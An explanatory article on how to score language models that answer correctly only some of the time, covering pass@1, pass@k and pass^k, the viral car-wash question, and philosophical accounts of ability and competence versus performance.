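# Whether a model that is sometimes right has a capability: pass rates, partial credit and claims of "sparks" of intelligence

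## How a model can be right on one attempt and wrong on the next

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, writes its answers a small piece at a time and picks each piece partly at random. The same question, asked twice in the same words, can therefore get one right answer and one wrong one. People who test these models have to decide how to score such mixed results and what the results are evidence of. The second problem is harder, and philosophers and psychologists have long argued over what it takes to have an ability.

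In early 2026, a question spread on social media: should someone who wants to wash their car walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away? The answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) reports 20 trials of this question on Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.6, with the instructions of a working software product placed before the question. The model recommended driving in six of the 20 trials.

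Can the model do this? "Yes" sits badly with the fourteen failures and "no" sits badly with the six successes. "Three times in ten" is accurate, but it only restates the count. The responses themselves make matters worse. Seven of the 20 mentioned that the car must be at the car wash, and only two of those seven went on to recommend driving. So four of the six right answers came without the reason that makes them right, while five responses contained the reason and still failed to draw the conclusion. (The study detected both things by matching phrases, so it may have missed a reason in unusual words.)

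### From token probabilities to a success probability

A model produces text in pieces called tokens, each a short word or part of a longer one. Given the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software around it draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again, repeating this until the answer is complete. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely tokens. The model is the same on every attempt and only the draws differ, but each token depends on all the tokens before it, so an early draw can determine the conclusion.

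Suppose, for illustration, that 80% of a model's responses to the car-wash question open with a remark about the distance and 20% with a remark about the car. If the first kind ends in "drive" one time in eight and the second kind always does, the model's chance of being right is 0.8 × 0.125 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.3. Real transcripts fit this pattern. Wunderlich's *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* put a 50-metre version of the question to each model ten times. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was right four times. In the examples quoted from it, the right answer starts from the need to have the car at the wash, and the wrong one starts from how short the distance is.

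The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. The success probability, p, is the chance that a given model, under fixed conditions, answers a given question correctly in one attempt. It equals the sum of the probabilities of all the answers that count as correct. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) uses much the same idea when it compares a model to an oracle that answers a question correctly at some fixed rate.

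Evaluators seldom know p. They estimate it from repeated attempts, and a handful of attempts pins it down poorly. Six successes in 20 are compatible, by the usual 95% standard, with any p from about 12% to about 54%. A run of failures is no proof that p is zero either, because a model with p = 0.1 fails ten times in a row about 35% of the time (0.9 to the tenth power). This matters for how one reads Wunderlich's results. Of his 53 models, five were right on all ten runs, 15 on some and 33 on none, and he concludes that the correct answer "isn't accessible" to those 33. Ten runs cannot establish that. One of the 33, Perplexity's Sonar, had in fact chosen "drive" when he first tried each model once. (Wunderlich writes for Opper, a company that sells a remedy for this kind of unreliability, though the raw counts are easy enough to interpret without his commentary.)

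Token sampling is the main cause of different answers to identical prompts. *STALE* (2026), a test of how models handle outdated memories, lists several other causes, including how a provider groups requests into batches and differences between the servers that run a model. Some variation therefore remains even when an evaluator turns off random sampling.

Stronger models also vary from one attempt to the next. *DrivingBench* (2026) had models steer a Toyota Corolla around a course marked with cones. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49% of the way on its first attempt before it drifted over the cone line, then finished the course and parked on its second. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 reached 9%, 10% and 45% on its three attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol was consistent but reached only 6% each time. A moving car is a less controlled setting than a text prompt, because small differences in what the cameras show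 also affect each attempt.

### What a benchmark averages

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Many benchmarks score by exact match, which gives full credit for the exact expected answer and none for anything else. Wunderlich's forced choice between "drive" and "walk" is scored this way. The model Sonar Pro received credit for four right answers in ten, even though its reason for driving was that walking burns calories and growing the food to replace them pollutes more than a 50-metre drive.

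When no one has the expected answer in advance, an evaluator needs a checker, which is a procedure that can tell whether a given answer is correct. Examples are test suites for computer code and proof assistants for mathematics. Checkers matter for models that are sometimes right. *Probabilistic Guarantees for Reducing Contextual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) points out that asking repeatedly makes it likely that at least one answer is correct, but picking one of the answers at random is no better than asking once.

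Evaluators use the term elicitation for the prompts, tools, settings or training that bring out what a model can do. The car-wash question shows how much elicitation can change a pass rate. In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Jo (2026) tried six prompts on the slightly older Claude Sonnet 4.5, 20 times each. The bare question scored 0%. Adding details about the user and the car brought the score to 30%, and an instruction to work through the situation, task, action and result brought it to 85%. In the later study, on Sonnet 4.6, that instruction alone gave 20 right answers out of 20, while the same instruction inside the product's longer prompt gave the six out of 20. So p for "Claude and the car-wash question" has to be measured separately for each set of conditions.

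Benchmarks usually report the pass rate, or pass@1, which is the share of single attempts that succeed, averaged over the questions. Each question has its own success probability p, and the average hides how p varies between questions. On a ten-question test, a model with p = 0.3 on every question has the same expected score, 30%, as a model with p = 1 on three questions and p = 0 on the other seven. If the evaluator runs the test again, the second model gets the same three questions right, but the first probably gets a different set right.

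Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the two cases with a standard identity from statistics:

total variance = variance of p between questions + average of p(1 − p) within questions

For both imaginary models, the total variance is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. All of it lies within questions for the first model and between questions for the second. Real tests can show a similar pattern. NIST's *New Report* (2026), from the US government's standards institute, compares two sets of reasoning tasks on which a group of models averaged roughly 83%. One set has word problems about small tables, and the other has arguments to judge valid or invalid. The models were more consistent on each table problem, but the table problems differed more from one another, which the average alone does not show.

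### Repeats, rewordings and neighbouring questions

"The model gets it right some of the time" can describe at least three different findings, and people often run them together.

Most simply, a model can answer the same prompt differently on repeated attempts. Washington State University's *AI gets a D* describes an experiment in which Mesut Cicek and colleagues gave ChatGPT 719 hypotheses from business journals and asked ten times, in identical words, whether research had upheld each one. The 2025 version of ChatGPT was right 80% of the time. ChatGPT judged several hypotheses true five times and false five times. p describes this variation between answers to an identically worded question.

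A model can also answer a question correctly in one wording and incorrectly in another with the same meaning. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) had a model paraphrase about 53,000 multiple-choice questions five times each, then tested 34 models on the paraphrases. They always took a model's most likely answer, so randomness in sampling didn't affect the results. Scores still fell significantly, though the ranking of the models stayed fairly stable.

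*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range of changes, including typos, stray spaces and padding characters, and found rankings much less stable. A single kind of change altered the order of models in 63% of cases. The choice of models may explain part of the disagreement, since Lunardi's 34 models ranged from near-guessing to 87% accuracy, and a wide spread of scores makes changes in order less likely. Romanou and colleagues attribute up to half of a model's variation in correctness to changes of form. But they ran each version only once, so some of that share may be ordinary sampling variation, and they present it as an upper bound.

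A model's results can also vary across different questions of the same kind. In *The “Question Neighbourhood” Approach for Systematic Evaluation of Code-Generating LLMs*, Honarvar, Rei and Donaldson built a benchmark from programming problems with changeable parts, so that each template produces a "neighbourhood" of very similar problems, with a checker to judge the solutions. A model that solves only some problems in a neighbourhood may still get the same result every time it attempts any one of them.

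Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, assembled 1,145 questions similar to the car-wash question, in which numbers and practical details distract from a plan that cannot work, such as refuelling a battery-electric car at a petrol station. Claude Opus 4.6, which was right ten times out of ten in Wunderlich's test, avoided the trap on 44.5% of them. The best of the 12 models they tested reached 54.8%. These percentages are a poor guide to everyday use, because Wu and colleagues selected and rewrote questions until a strong model failed them. Even so, they show that a model can have p = 1 on a famous question and still often fail on the type of question that question is supposed to represent.

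How much each source of variation matters depends on the test and on what the evaluator wants to know. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026), the prompt accounted for 36% of the variation in the originality of responses, and repeated sampling for 11%. For the number of ideas, the prompt accounted for 4% and repeated sampling for 34%. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, examined MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of academic and professional subjects, and found that differences between questions made up about 80% of the uncertainty in the overall score. An evaluator with a fixed budget therefore did better on MMLU to add questions than to repeat them. Wang recommends repeating questions when comparing two models on the same set, because much of the variation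 in difficulty then cancels out and random sampling typically accounts for the larger part of what remains.

### People who are sometimes right

People are inconsistent in the same way. A child learning long division gets some sums right and others wrong, and may fail on Tuesday at a sum that went well on Monday. Schools usually set several problems on one skill, partly because a pupil who meets the same problem twice may remember it. Psychologists have a formal theory for this, called generalizability theory, which dates from the 1970s and separates the error due to the choice of questions, the choice of markers and the occasion of the test. Messing's analysis of language models adapts this theory.

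An evaluator can measure how reliably a model answers a question by starting it afresh a thousand times, but cannot do the same with a person, who, as Wang notes, cannot completely forget an earlier attempt. This makes comparisons between models and people easy to get wrong. Wunderlich also had a survey company put the car-wash question to 10,000 people, of whom 71.5% chose to drive, and he remarks that GPT-5, with seven right out of ten, was about as reliable as the average human. But GPT-5's score comes from repeated attempts by one system, while each person answered only once, so the survey does not measure how reliable any one person is. Its result would be the same if every respondent had a 71.5% chance of answering "drive", or if 71.5% of them would always give that answer and the rest never would.

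### Three disputes

One dispute is about how to score repeated attempts at a question. An evaluator can report the average success rate, whether at least one attempt succeeded (pass@k), or whether all of them did (pass^k). A model that succeeds on six of 20 attempts scores 30% by the first method, passes by the second and fails by the third. *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies that test AI, advises running several trials per question and warns that the method of combining them changes what the test measures. It leaves evaluators to pick the method that suits their purpose. Exact-match scoring also gives partly correct answers the same mark as nonsense.

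A model's score depends on the temperature, the prompt and how much the model reasons before it answers, so evaluators need some basis for deciding which settings are fair.

The most contested question is whether a model that succeeds only some of the time is competent, meaning able to do the task under suitable conditions. Wunderlich thinks so. He writes of a model that scored six out of ten that "the capability is clearly in the weights", the numbers a model acquires in training. Wu and colleagues go further and describe even outright failures on their trap questions as failures of elicitation, since the models could often supply the missing common sense once the distracting task was removed. IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think* describes sceptics on social media who took the wrong answers as confirmation that AI is not so intelligent after all. The same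 disagreement recurs on a larger scale in the debates over "emergent abilities" in larger models and over Microsoft researchers' 2023 claim that GPT-4 showed "sparks" of general intelligence.

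## When a success shows ability and a failure does not rule it out

In 1975 the philosopher Anthony Kenny described a hopeless darts player who hits the bull once in a lifetime. The player can't repeat the throw, and Kenny concluded that he lacks the ability to hit the bull. J. L. Austin had described the reverse case in a 1956 lecture. A good golfer misses a very short putt and is annoyed with himself because he could have holed it. Nobody would conclude from the miss that he can't sink short putts.

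If Kenny and Austin are right, a single success or failure does not settle whether an ability is present. Wunderlich had slightly more data on the car-wash question, and he took six right answers in ten as evidence of a capability and ten wrong answers as evidence of its absence.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) explains that Kenny's wider aim was to show that ability is not simply a kind of possibility. Whatever happens is possible, so if "he can hit the bull" meant only that a hit was possible, a single hit would prove it true. In another of Kenny's examples, someone with a face-down pack of cards can always produce a card that is either red or black, but can't produce a red card on request, or a black card on request. Similarly, a language model that always produces an answer, right or wrong, may still be unable to produce the right one on request.

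In a weak sense of "able", people are able to do whatever they actually do. The philosopher Alfred Mele gives the example of someone who rolls a six with a fair die. He contrasts this with a sense of "able" that requires some control over the result, and most of the dispute is about how much control is required.

### What would happen if you tried

The best-known account of ability, the "conditional analysis", goes back at least to David Hume. It holds that you can do X if and only if you would do X were you to try. An obvious strength of this account is that it doesn't confuse what people rarely do with what they can't do. *Chance, Ability, and Control* (Mandelkern, 2023) gives the example of a philosophy professor in the middle of a lecture, who is able to take off her shoes and walk out, though she almost certainly won't.

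Philosophers have found counterexamples in both directions to the idea that someone is able to do something if and only if they would do it if they chose or tried to. Keith Lehrer imagined a man with a pathological aversion to small red sweets. He would take one if he chose to, but he can't bring himself to choose to, so he lacks the ability. Austin's golfer had the ability to hole his putt, even though he tried and missed.

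A defender can answer the golf case by separating general from specific ability. A trained tennis player who is miles from a court, with no racket, still has the general ability to serve but lacks the specific ability, because she is in no position to serve now. Similarly, the golfer might lack the specific ability to hole that putt on that stroke but keep the general ability to hole putts like it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to John Langshaw Austin*, Austin himself distinguished general abilities from opportunities to use them and from particular uses. This distinction does not resolve Lehrer's case.

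In other cases, a person who can do X fails because she tries to do X. Someone who tries to breathe normally for five minutes will think about breathing and fail, although he breathes normally whenever he plays the piano. Mandelkern also describes an excellent darts player who, without knowing it, sees everything mirror-reversed. She can hit the left side of the board, but only by aiming at the right. To handle such cases, Mandelkern and two colleagues proposed in 2017 that a person can do X if there is some action open to her that would lead her to do X if she tried it. Similarly, Claude Sonnet 4.5 never solved the bare car-wash question in Jo's trials, but usually solved it when the prompt also told it to set out the situation and the task before choosing an action.

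### What share of successes is enough

Romy Jaster's "success view", from her 2020 book, replaces the single conditional with a proportion. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's simplified version, a person has the ability to do X if she succeeds in a large enough share of the relevant situations, actual or merely possible, in which she intends to do X. This explains both opening cases, because one miss by a golfer who holes nearly all the short putts he attempts, or one hit by a darts player who misses nearly all his throws, barely changes the proportion.

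The definition leaves two things open, however: which situations are relevant, and what proportion is high enough.

The choice of situations can change the answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded on the car-wash question 100% of the time when a short instruction stood alone, but 30% of the time when the instruction was inside a product's long prompt. If the two situations count equally, its success rate is 65%. The model is the same for all three figures, which differ only in the situations they count.

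The proportion of successes is not enough to show ability, as an example from Kenny illustrates. He says that he can't spell "seize", because he never remembers whether it is an exception to the rule about "i" before "e". He guesses, and gets it right 50 times in 100. A basketball player who sank half her shots from the halfway line would be very skilled, but Kenny's 50% shows no skill because he is choosing between only two spellings. A success rate therefore has to be compared with the chance baseline, the score that guessing alone would reach. The car-wash result of 30% is below that baseline, since a random choice would be "drive" half the time.

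Mandelkern rejects both thresholds and the idea that ability requires control. His main example is Susie, a small child who throws darts wildly and hits the bullseye about once in a thousand throws. She will throw at 3 pm, and he argues that the natural estimate of the chance that she will be able to hit the bullseye then is 0.1%. If ability required control or a good chance of success, everyone would already know that Susie lacks it, and the estimate would be zero.

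Perhaps people who say 0.1% are estimating the chance that she *will* hit the bull. Mandelkern tests this by supposing there is only a 50% chance that she throws. The chance that she will hit the bull drops to 0.05%, but the chance that she can hit it still seems to be 0.1%. This matches the probability that she succeeds if she tries, as a conditional account predicts. He concludes that a person who tries and succeeds, even by a fluke, was able to do it.

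The evidence is thin by the standards of an experiment. It consists of his own judgments and what he calls informal polling, and he reports that some people who agree about Susie have unclear intuitions about cases like Kenny's card example. He thinks "she can draw a red card" sounds odd because nobody knows what trying to draw a red card would involve. If she irrationally believes that thinking hard about red will help, he finds it natural to say that there is a 50% chance she can draw one. *Abilities and Success* instead treats Kenny's cases as real counterexamples to the claim that success proves ability, though it grants that the claim is tempting because it is odd to say that someone who has done something had been unable to do it.

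The two sides are closer on questions about models than they seem. Mandelkern's argument concerns a single occasion, such as the throw at 3 pm. He accepts that one lucky bullseye does not make Susie generally able to hit bullseyes, and that being generally able may just mean generally succeeding when one tries. People who say that a model "can do long division" are making a claim about general ability. On Mandelkern's view, a model with a success probability of 0.3 has a 30% chance of being able to answer correctly on the next attempt, and it was able to on each attempt that succeeded. Someone could accept this and still deny that the model has the general ability.

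Mandelkern also gives the example of a lift, which does not itself try to do anything. Suppose that a lift loaded with 3,000 pounds has a 70% chance of working normally and a 30% chance of snapping its cable. Mandelkern says there is then a 70% chance that it is able to carry 3,000 pounds, and that the person who loads it does the trying. This may be right about the next load, but no inspector would rate that lift for 3,000 pounds.

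### UNIFORM, and Kevin's vases

In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin apply this literature to language models. They define the model as only the mathematical function that scores every possible next token. They count the prompt, the temperature, the rule for drawing tokens and even the procedure that cuts text into tokens as "background conditions", like the lighting during an eye test. A better prompt can therefore improve a model's results without changing what the model is capable of.

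Harding and Sharadin's most extreme example is an imaginary model called UNIFORM. It ignores its input and draws every token at random from the whole vocabulary, with equal probability. UNIFORM could give any answer a real model has ever given. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, its chance of producing a particular ten-token answer is about one in 10^47. If a single possible success were enough for a capability, UNIFORM would be capable of everything a model can express in text. They think almost no claims about its abilities are true.

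Kevin says he can tell Ming dynasty vases from forgeries. If he is tested on one vase, he has an even chance of being right by guessing, but if he is tested on ten, he would guess them all correctly only about once in a thousand tests. So an account of capability needs a condition of *reliability*. Other things being equal, the more reliably a model succeeds, the stronger the evidence that it has the capability. For the same reason, one hand-picked example of a model's success is weak evidence.

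Kevin might also fail despite having the ability, because the room is dark or something distracts him. Harding and Sharadin therefore require an account of capability to separate *competence*, what a system can do under suitable conditions, from *performance*, what it does on a particular occasion.

Their remaining requirement is *non-coincidence*. Kevin could get every vase right and still be unable to detect forgeries. He may have seen these vases before and remembered their labels. Or he may be picking out the battered vases, in a collection where those happen to be the forgeries. In either case, testing him on a new set of vases would reveal that he can't detect forgeries.

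A language model's high score on a test is poor evidence of ability if crude rules or memorised answers could explain it. In 2019 McCoy and colleagues studied BERT, an early language model from Google, on tests of whether one sentence follows from another. BERT scored well, largely because its answers fitted a few crude rules, such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. That rule would accept "the clerk thanked the judge" as a consequence of "the judge thanked the clerk". When they wrote examples on which the rules gave wrong answers, BERT's results fell. In 2023 Kıcıman and colleagues found that GPT-4 had largely memorised a public dataset of causes and effects used to test causal reasoning, so its score on that dataset was poor evidence that it could work out which of two things causes the other.

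Whether a model has a capability is less clear when it has memorised every case. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, deny that a model with a giant table of memorised sums is competent at addition, because it couldn't handle a sum outside the table. Harding and Sharadin are more permissive. If Kevin had memorised every Ming vase in existence, they would say that he can detect forgeries. A complete table of two-digit sums is feasible, since there are only 8,100 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers. By Harding and Sharadin's standard, a model that relied on such a table could count as able to add two-digit numbers, even if it couldn't add three-digit ones. The disagreement is mostly about how broadly to describe the capability, so a claim like "can add" is risky unless the evaluator has tested sums that the model is unlikely to have encountered.

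### Telling an attempt from a coincidence

Harding and Sharadin think that most people who build and test models use a simple definition, by which a model can do X if it reliably does X under some background conditions. They reject this definition because of cases like one where a user tells a model to output 57 whatever the question, and then asks for 23 + 34. The model outputs 57, which is correct, but it hasn't added the numbers.

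Their own definition adds a condition borrowed from the conditional analysis. A model is able to do X if, under some background conditions, it reliably succeeds across questions when its output is best explained as directed at doing X. They call this directedness *trying* for convenience, but the definition doesn't require that a model really tries to do anything. The best explanation is the one that best predicts how the output would change if the input were different.

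An evaluator can therefore test whether an output counts as an attempt at X. It does if it changes when the evaluator alters something that matters to X and stays the same when the evaluator alters something that doesn't. For addition, the output should change when the evaluator replaces 23 with 24, but not when they replace "+" with "plus". The table shows what to expect from a model that can add, with and without a misleading instruction before the sum.

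| Instruction before "What is 23 + 34?" | Original answer | 23 becomes 24 | "+" becomes "plus" | Best explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57 | 58 | 57 | Adding |
| Always output 57 | 57 | 57 | 57 | Copying the number |
| Output a random number from 50 to 60 | 57 | Any number from 50 to 60 | Any number from 50 to 60 | Picking at random |

All three prompts produced the same right answer, but only the first answer is evidence of addition. When the model copies, its output stays the same even after a change that should affect it, and when it picks at random, its output varies even when nothing relevant has changed.

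To evaluate a model by this method, the evaluator asks it many questions under several sets of conditions, discards the outputs that fail a test for being an attempt, and measures the success rate among the rest. Harding and Sharadin warn that the result becomes less trustworthy the more outputs the evaluator discards. They also want the evaluator to fix the test in advance, because otherwise it would be easy to decide afterward that the failures weren't attempts.

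The distinction between trying and succeeding fits models that refuse requests well. Chatbots trained on human feedback to turn down harmful requests rarely produce hate speech, but the right prompt can still elicit it, so Harding and Sharadin conclude that the training mostly changes how often a model tries and leaves the capability in place. They use the same distinction to sort prompting methods. Worked examples in the prompt help get a model to attempt the intended task, while telling it to reason step by step makes an attempt more likely to succeed.

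The problem in Lehrer's red sweets example also arises for models. If training were so effective that no prompt could ever get the model to attempt hate speech, we would want to say that the training had removed the ability. Yet it might still be true that the model would succeed *if* it tried. Harding and Sharadin acknowledge the problem and suggest the same repair that Mandelkern and his colleagues made for people, which is to ask whether any action practically available to the model would lead to the result.

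They also describe other limits of the test. It uses only behaviour, so it can't distinguish two capabilities that would produce the same outputs in all conditions, such as genuine understanding of a text and an equally effective sensitivity to word statistics. For some tasks, every change to the input matters. For example, it is hard to alter a sentence without altering its correct translation. In such cases, they expect researchers will have to examine the model's internal computation.

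### A model that is right 30% of the time

On this account, Claude Sonnet 4.6's 30% score on the car-wash question inside the product's prompt does not by itself count against the model. The definition requires success only under *some* set of conditions, and the model had a perfect score with the short instruction alone.

The perfect score doesn't prove much either, since every trial used the same question and the definition concerns success across a range of questions. An evaluator could begin by changing a detail that changes the right answer. If the car is already at the car wash and its owner wants to go there to watch the cleaning, the sensible answer is to walk. A model that had only memorised "drive" from the discussion on social media would still answer "drive".

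A model's success rate depends on which outputs count as attempts. Suppose two models each answer 30 out of 100 questions correctly. One attempts all 100 and gets 70 wrong, while the other declines 70 and gets the remaining 30 right. Both have a pass rate of 30%, but if the evaluator discards refusals, the second model's success rate is 100% and the first's is still 30%. Only the second model then looks capable, but with so many outputs discarded, the evaluator should check whether it declined all the hard questions.

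In the car-wash trials, one might count a response as an attempt only if it mentions that the car has to be at the car wash, and treat the others as answers to a different question, about whether 100 metres is worth a drive. Two of the seven attempts then succeeded, or 29%, so the change of method barely alters the pass rate. The rule excludes the four other right answers as coincidences. The figure is only a rough indication, because it is based on seven responses and a crude method of detecting reasons, but it is evidence against the idea that the model would have been right if it had thought of the car.

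Random sampling causes a problem that doesn't appear in the addition example. The test requires an output to stay the same under changes that don't matter, but a model with a success probability of 0.3 often gives a different answer when asked the identical question again. Taken literally, the test would put its right answers in the same class as the random numbers between 50 and 60. A natural fix is to compare rates instead of single outputs. Suppose the model answers "drive" in 30% of runs, still does so in 30% after a rewording, and drops to 2% when the car is already at the wash. Then its answers do depend on where the car is, though not strongly enough to make it reliable. If the rate stayed at 30% in all three versions, the answers wouldn't depend on the car's location at all.

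Harding and Sharadin also list the random seed, the number that fixes the sequence of random draws, among the background conditions, so "reliably" needs to cover different draws as well as different questions. If a model has a 0.3 probability of answering each of ten questions correctly, a given seed produces ten right answers with a probability of 0.3 to the tenth power, or about one in 170,000. Someone who tried a few million seeds would probably find several that gave a perfect score, and could then claim that the model never fails under those conditions. The requirement of non-coincidence rules out this claim, because those seeds would stop giving perfect scores as soon as anyone reworded the questions.

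The definition sets no numerical threshold for reliability, so it doesn't settle whether 30% is reliable, even if that is the model's best rate on genuine attempts. Harding and Sharadin say only that the threshold depends on the capability, and that for some harmful capabilities a single success might be worrying. In effect, the person making the claim sets the threshold to suit its purpose, so two people who agree about every number may still disagree about whether the model "can do it". A claim that a model has a capability is therefore incomplete without a success rate and a description of the conditions.

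A low average can hide a narrower capability that would meet any pass-rate threshold. A model that was always right on sums with no carrying, and always wrong on the rest, would score about 24% on randomly chosen pairs of two-digit numbers. Calling it "24% able to add" would miss that it can add when no carrying is needed.

### Competence without performance

In 1965, the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, what speakers know about their language, from performance, what they manage to say and understand. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, illustrates the distinction with a native English speaker who accidentally says "I swimmed yesterday" despite knowing the past tense of "swim". People also lose track of sentences with several nested clauses, and the usual explanation is that they run out of working memory, not that they lack the grammar.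 By contrast, someone who knows only English fails to understand Mandarin because they lack knowledge of the language.

The distinction has changed what psychologists believe about infants. Babies drop toys, seemingly unaware that they will fall, but they also have poor control of their hands, so dropping a toy is weak evidence of what they expect it to do. When researchers showed them an object that seemed to float, the babies looked at it for longer than at an object resting on a surface, as if surprised.

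Firestone argues that researchers who compare people with machines should make the same allowances, and gives cases in which doing so changed the result. In one, image-recognition systems had confidently labelled certain meaningless patterns as familiar things, such as a crossword puzzle, which looked bizarre. The systems had to choose from a fixed list of labels that had no option like "stripes and swirls". When Zhou and Firestone gave people the same patterns and a similarly limited choice, the people chose the machine's label more often than chance would predict.

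Millière and Rathkopf apply the idea to language models. They define competence without reference to knowledge, as a system's computational capacity to meet a standard of success under ideal conditions. A student can do well in an exam without being competent by cheating, and a competent student can do badly because of panic. They think researchers readily suspect language models of something like cheating but seldom consider whether a failure has an incidental cause, such as panic in the student's case. They call such causes *auxiliary factors* and describe three kinds.

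Some failures come from demands of the task that have nothing to do with the ability under test. Hu and Frank (2024) studied whether models are sensitive to grammar, using pairs such as "every child has studied" and "every child have studied". They tested this both by asking a model which sentence was better English and by comparing the probabilities it assigned to the two sentences. Comparing probabilities often gave better results. A model may thus favour grammatical sentences in the text it predicts and still do badly when asked to judge them, because judging a sentence is an additional task, just as explaining a language's rules is an additional task for someone who speaks it well.

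Lampinen (2023) found that an earlier comparison had tested people and models under different conditions. Lakretz and colleagues had tested both on sentences with deeply nested clauses, in which a verb has to agree with a distant subject, and people did better. But the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models got the sentences with no introduction. When Lampinen put a few worked examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences nested more deeply than any the people had been tested on. The original comparison was still uneven even if the examples taught the models the skill instead of revealing it, because the people's training could have done the same.

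A model can also fail a question it is able to answer because it was allowed too little computation. Geiping and colleagues (2025) built a model that repeats an internal processing step as many times as the evaluator chooses before it answers. In one test item, a speaker making lamps by putting glow sticks in mason jars had to get larger jars because something was too big, and the model had to fill in what that was. It favoured "jars" with few repetitions and the correct answer, "glow sticks", with more. For most language models, the corresponding limit is on how much reasoning they may write out before they answer. Muennighoff and colleagues (2025) found that raising this limit improved scores on hard mathematics and science questions.

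Millière and Rathkopf call the remaining kind *mechanistic interference*, in which one process inside a model disrupts another. Nanda and colleagues trained a small network on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock face. The network developed a general method for solving these sums but kept making mistakes on new ones until the many answers it had memorised faded later in training. This is the clearest of the examples because the researchers could identify the method inside the network instead of inferring it from occasional successes.

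### When an excuse for failure is legitimate

One objection is that if any failure might be due to an auxiliary factor, no failure can count against a model. An enthusiast could always say that the right prompt would have worked, so the claim that the model is competent would be impossible to refute.

But an excuse of this kind is a claim about causes, and it can be false. Millière and Rathkopf accept such an excuse only if the cause of the failure lies outside the parts and operations that produce the system's successes. A dark room meets this criterion because darkness plays no part in how Kevin recognises a forgery, but ignorance of Ming glazes does not meet it. An evaluator who blames some factor should therefore be able to remove it, or compensate for it, and see fewer failures. Millière and Rathkopf regard looking inside the model as the most direct check.

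Firestone describes two cases in which researchers removed the likely obstacles to success and the subjects still failed. Chimpanzees that grow up around English speakers don't learn to speak, but that may be simply because they have the wrong vocal tract. So in the 1970s researchers raised a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky among people and taught him American Sign Language. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar. In the second case, Kim and colleagues tested nine image-recognition networks in 2018 on whether two simple shapes were the same or different. All nine stayed at or near chance. On one version of the problem, people needed six examples, while the best network couldn't get significantly above chance after a million. The pictures were simple and had only two possible labels, so neither blurred vision nor a restrictive list of labels could explain the result. Firestone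 concluded that these networks lacked the ability, but allowed that a still more accommodating test might prove him wrong.

Researchers often disagree about whether a failure has a cause separate from the ability being tested. In 2023 Webb and colleagues reported that language models matched or beat average human scores on letter puzzles such as "If ABC becomes ABE, what does MNO become?" Lewis and Mitchell (2024) repeated the puzzles with the alphabet in a scrambled order, and the models did much worse. They took this as a sign that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the scrambled version requires counting positions in an unfamiliar sequence, which those models did badly without a tool such as a code interpreter. Millière and Rathkopf find the reply plausible. People also have to keep track of positions, but they can look back at the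 scrambled alphabet on the page. A critic could answer that keeping track of positions is part of solving this kind of puzzle. The disagreement is partly about what "reasoning by analogy" includes, which no experiment will settle, but an experiment can show whether the errors disappear when a model has a reliable way to count.

By the same criterion, the product's long prompt is a fairly good excuse for the 14 failures in 20 car-wash trials, because removing it removed the failures and nothing in the short instruction that remained gave the answer away. Bad luck in sampling tokens is a much weaker excuse. Suppose a model must answer with one of two words and gives the right one a probability of 0.7. If the evaluator always takes the more likely word, the errors disappear, so it is reasonable to blame them on random sampling. If the right word has a probability of only 0.3, the same change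 makes the model wrong every time. In that case, random sampling was producing the successes, and the low probability came from the model itself.

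## Scoring repeated attempts: on average, at least once, every time

A model with a 30% chance of success on each attempt has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts and a 0.2% chance of succeeding all five times. Its score therefore depends heavily on whether an evaluator reports the average success rate (pass@1), the chance of at least one success in k attempts (pass@k) or the chance that all k succeed (pass^k).

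For a single question with success probability p:

- pass@1 = p
- pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k
- pass^k = p^k

All k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so pass@k, the probability that at least one succeeds, is 1 − (1 − p)^k. To score a whole benchmark, the evaluator calculates the measure for each question and then averages the results.

A pass@k or pass^k score means little unless k is reported. If a model sometimes gets a question right and sometimes wrong, pass@k rises towards 100% and pass^k falls towards zero as k grows, even though the model hasn't changed.

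The formulas also assume that attempts don't affect one another. The evaluator can easily ensure this with a chatbot by starting it afresh each time. It takes more care with an agent, a model that works through a task in many steps with tools such as a web browser or a command line. An agent may change files as it works, and *Beyond Pass@k* (Jiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) points out that the evaluator has to undo such changes between runs.

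### Estimating pass@k and pass^k

An evaluator who has seen three successes in ten attempts can only estimate p. Putting 3/10 into the formulas gives biased estimates, in this case 1 − 0.7^5 = 0.832 for pass@5 and 0.3^2 = 0.09 for pass^2. If she repeated the experiment many times, her estimates of pass@k would be too low on average and her estimates of pass^k too high.

The standard estimates avoid the bias by counting. Write n for the number of attempts, c for the number that succeeded, and C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k things out of n. Now imagine drawing k of the n attempts at random, without putting any back. There are C(n, k) possible draws, of which C(n − c, k) contain only failures and C(c, k) contain only successes. This gives:

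- pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)
- pass^k ≈ C(c, k) / C(n, k)

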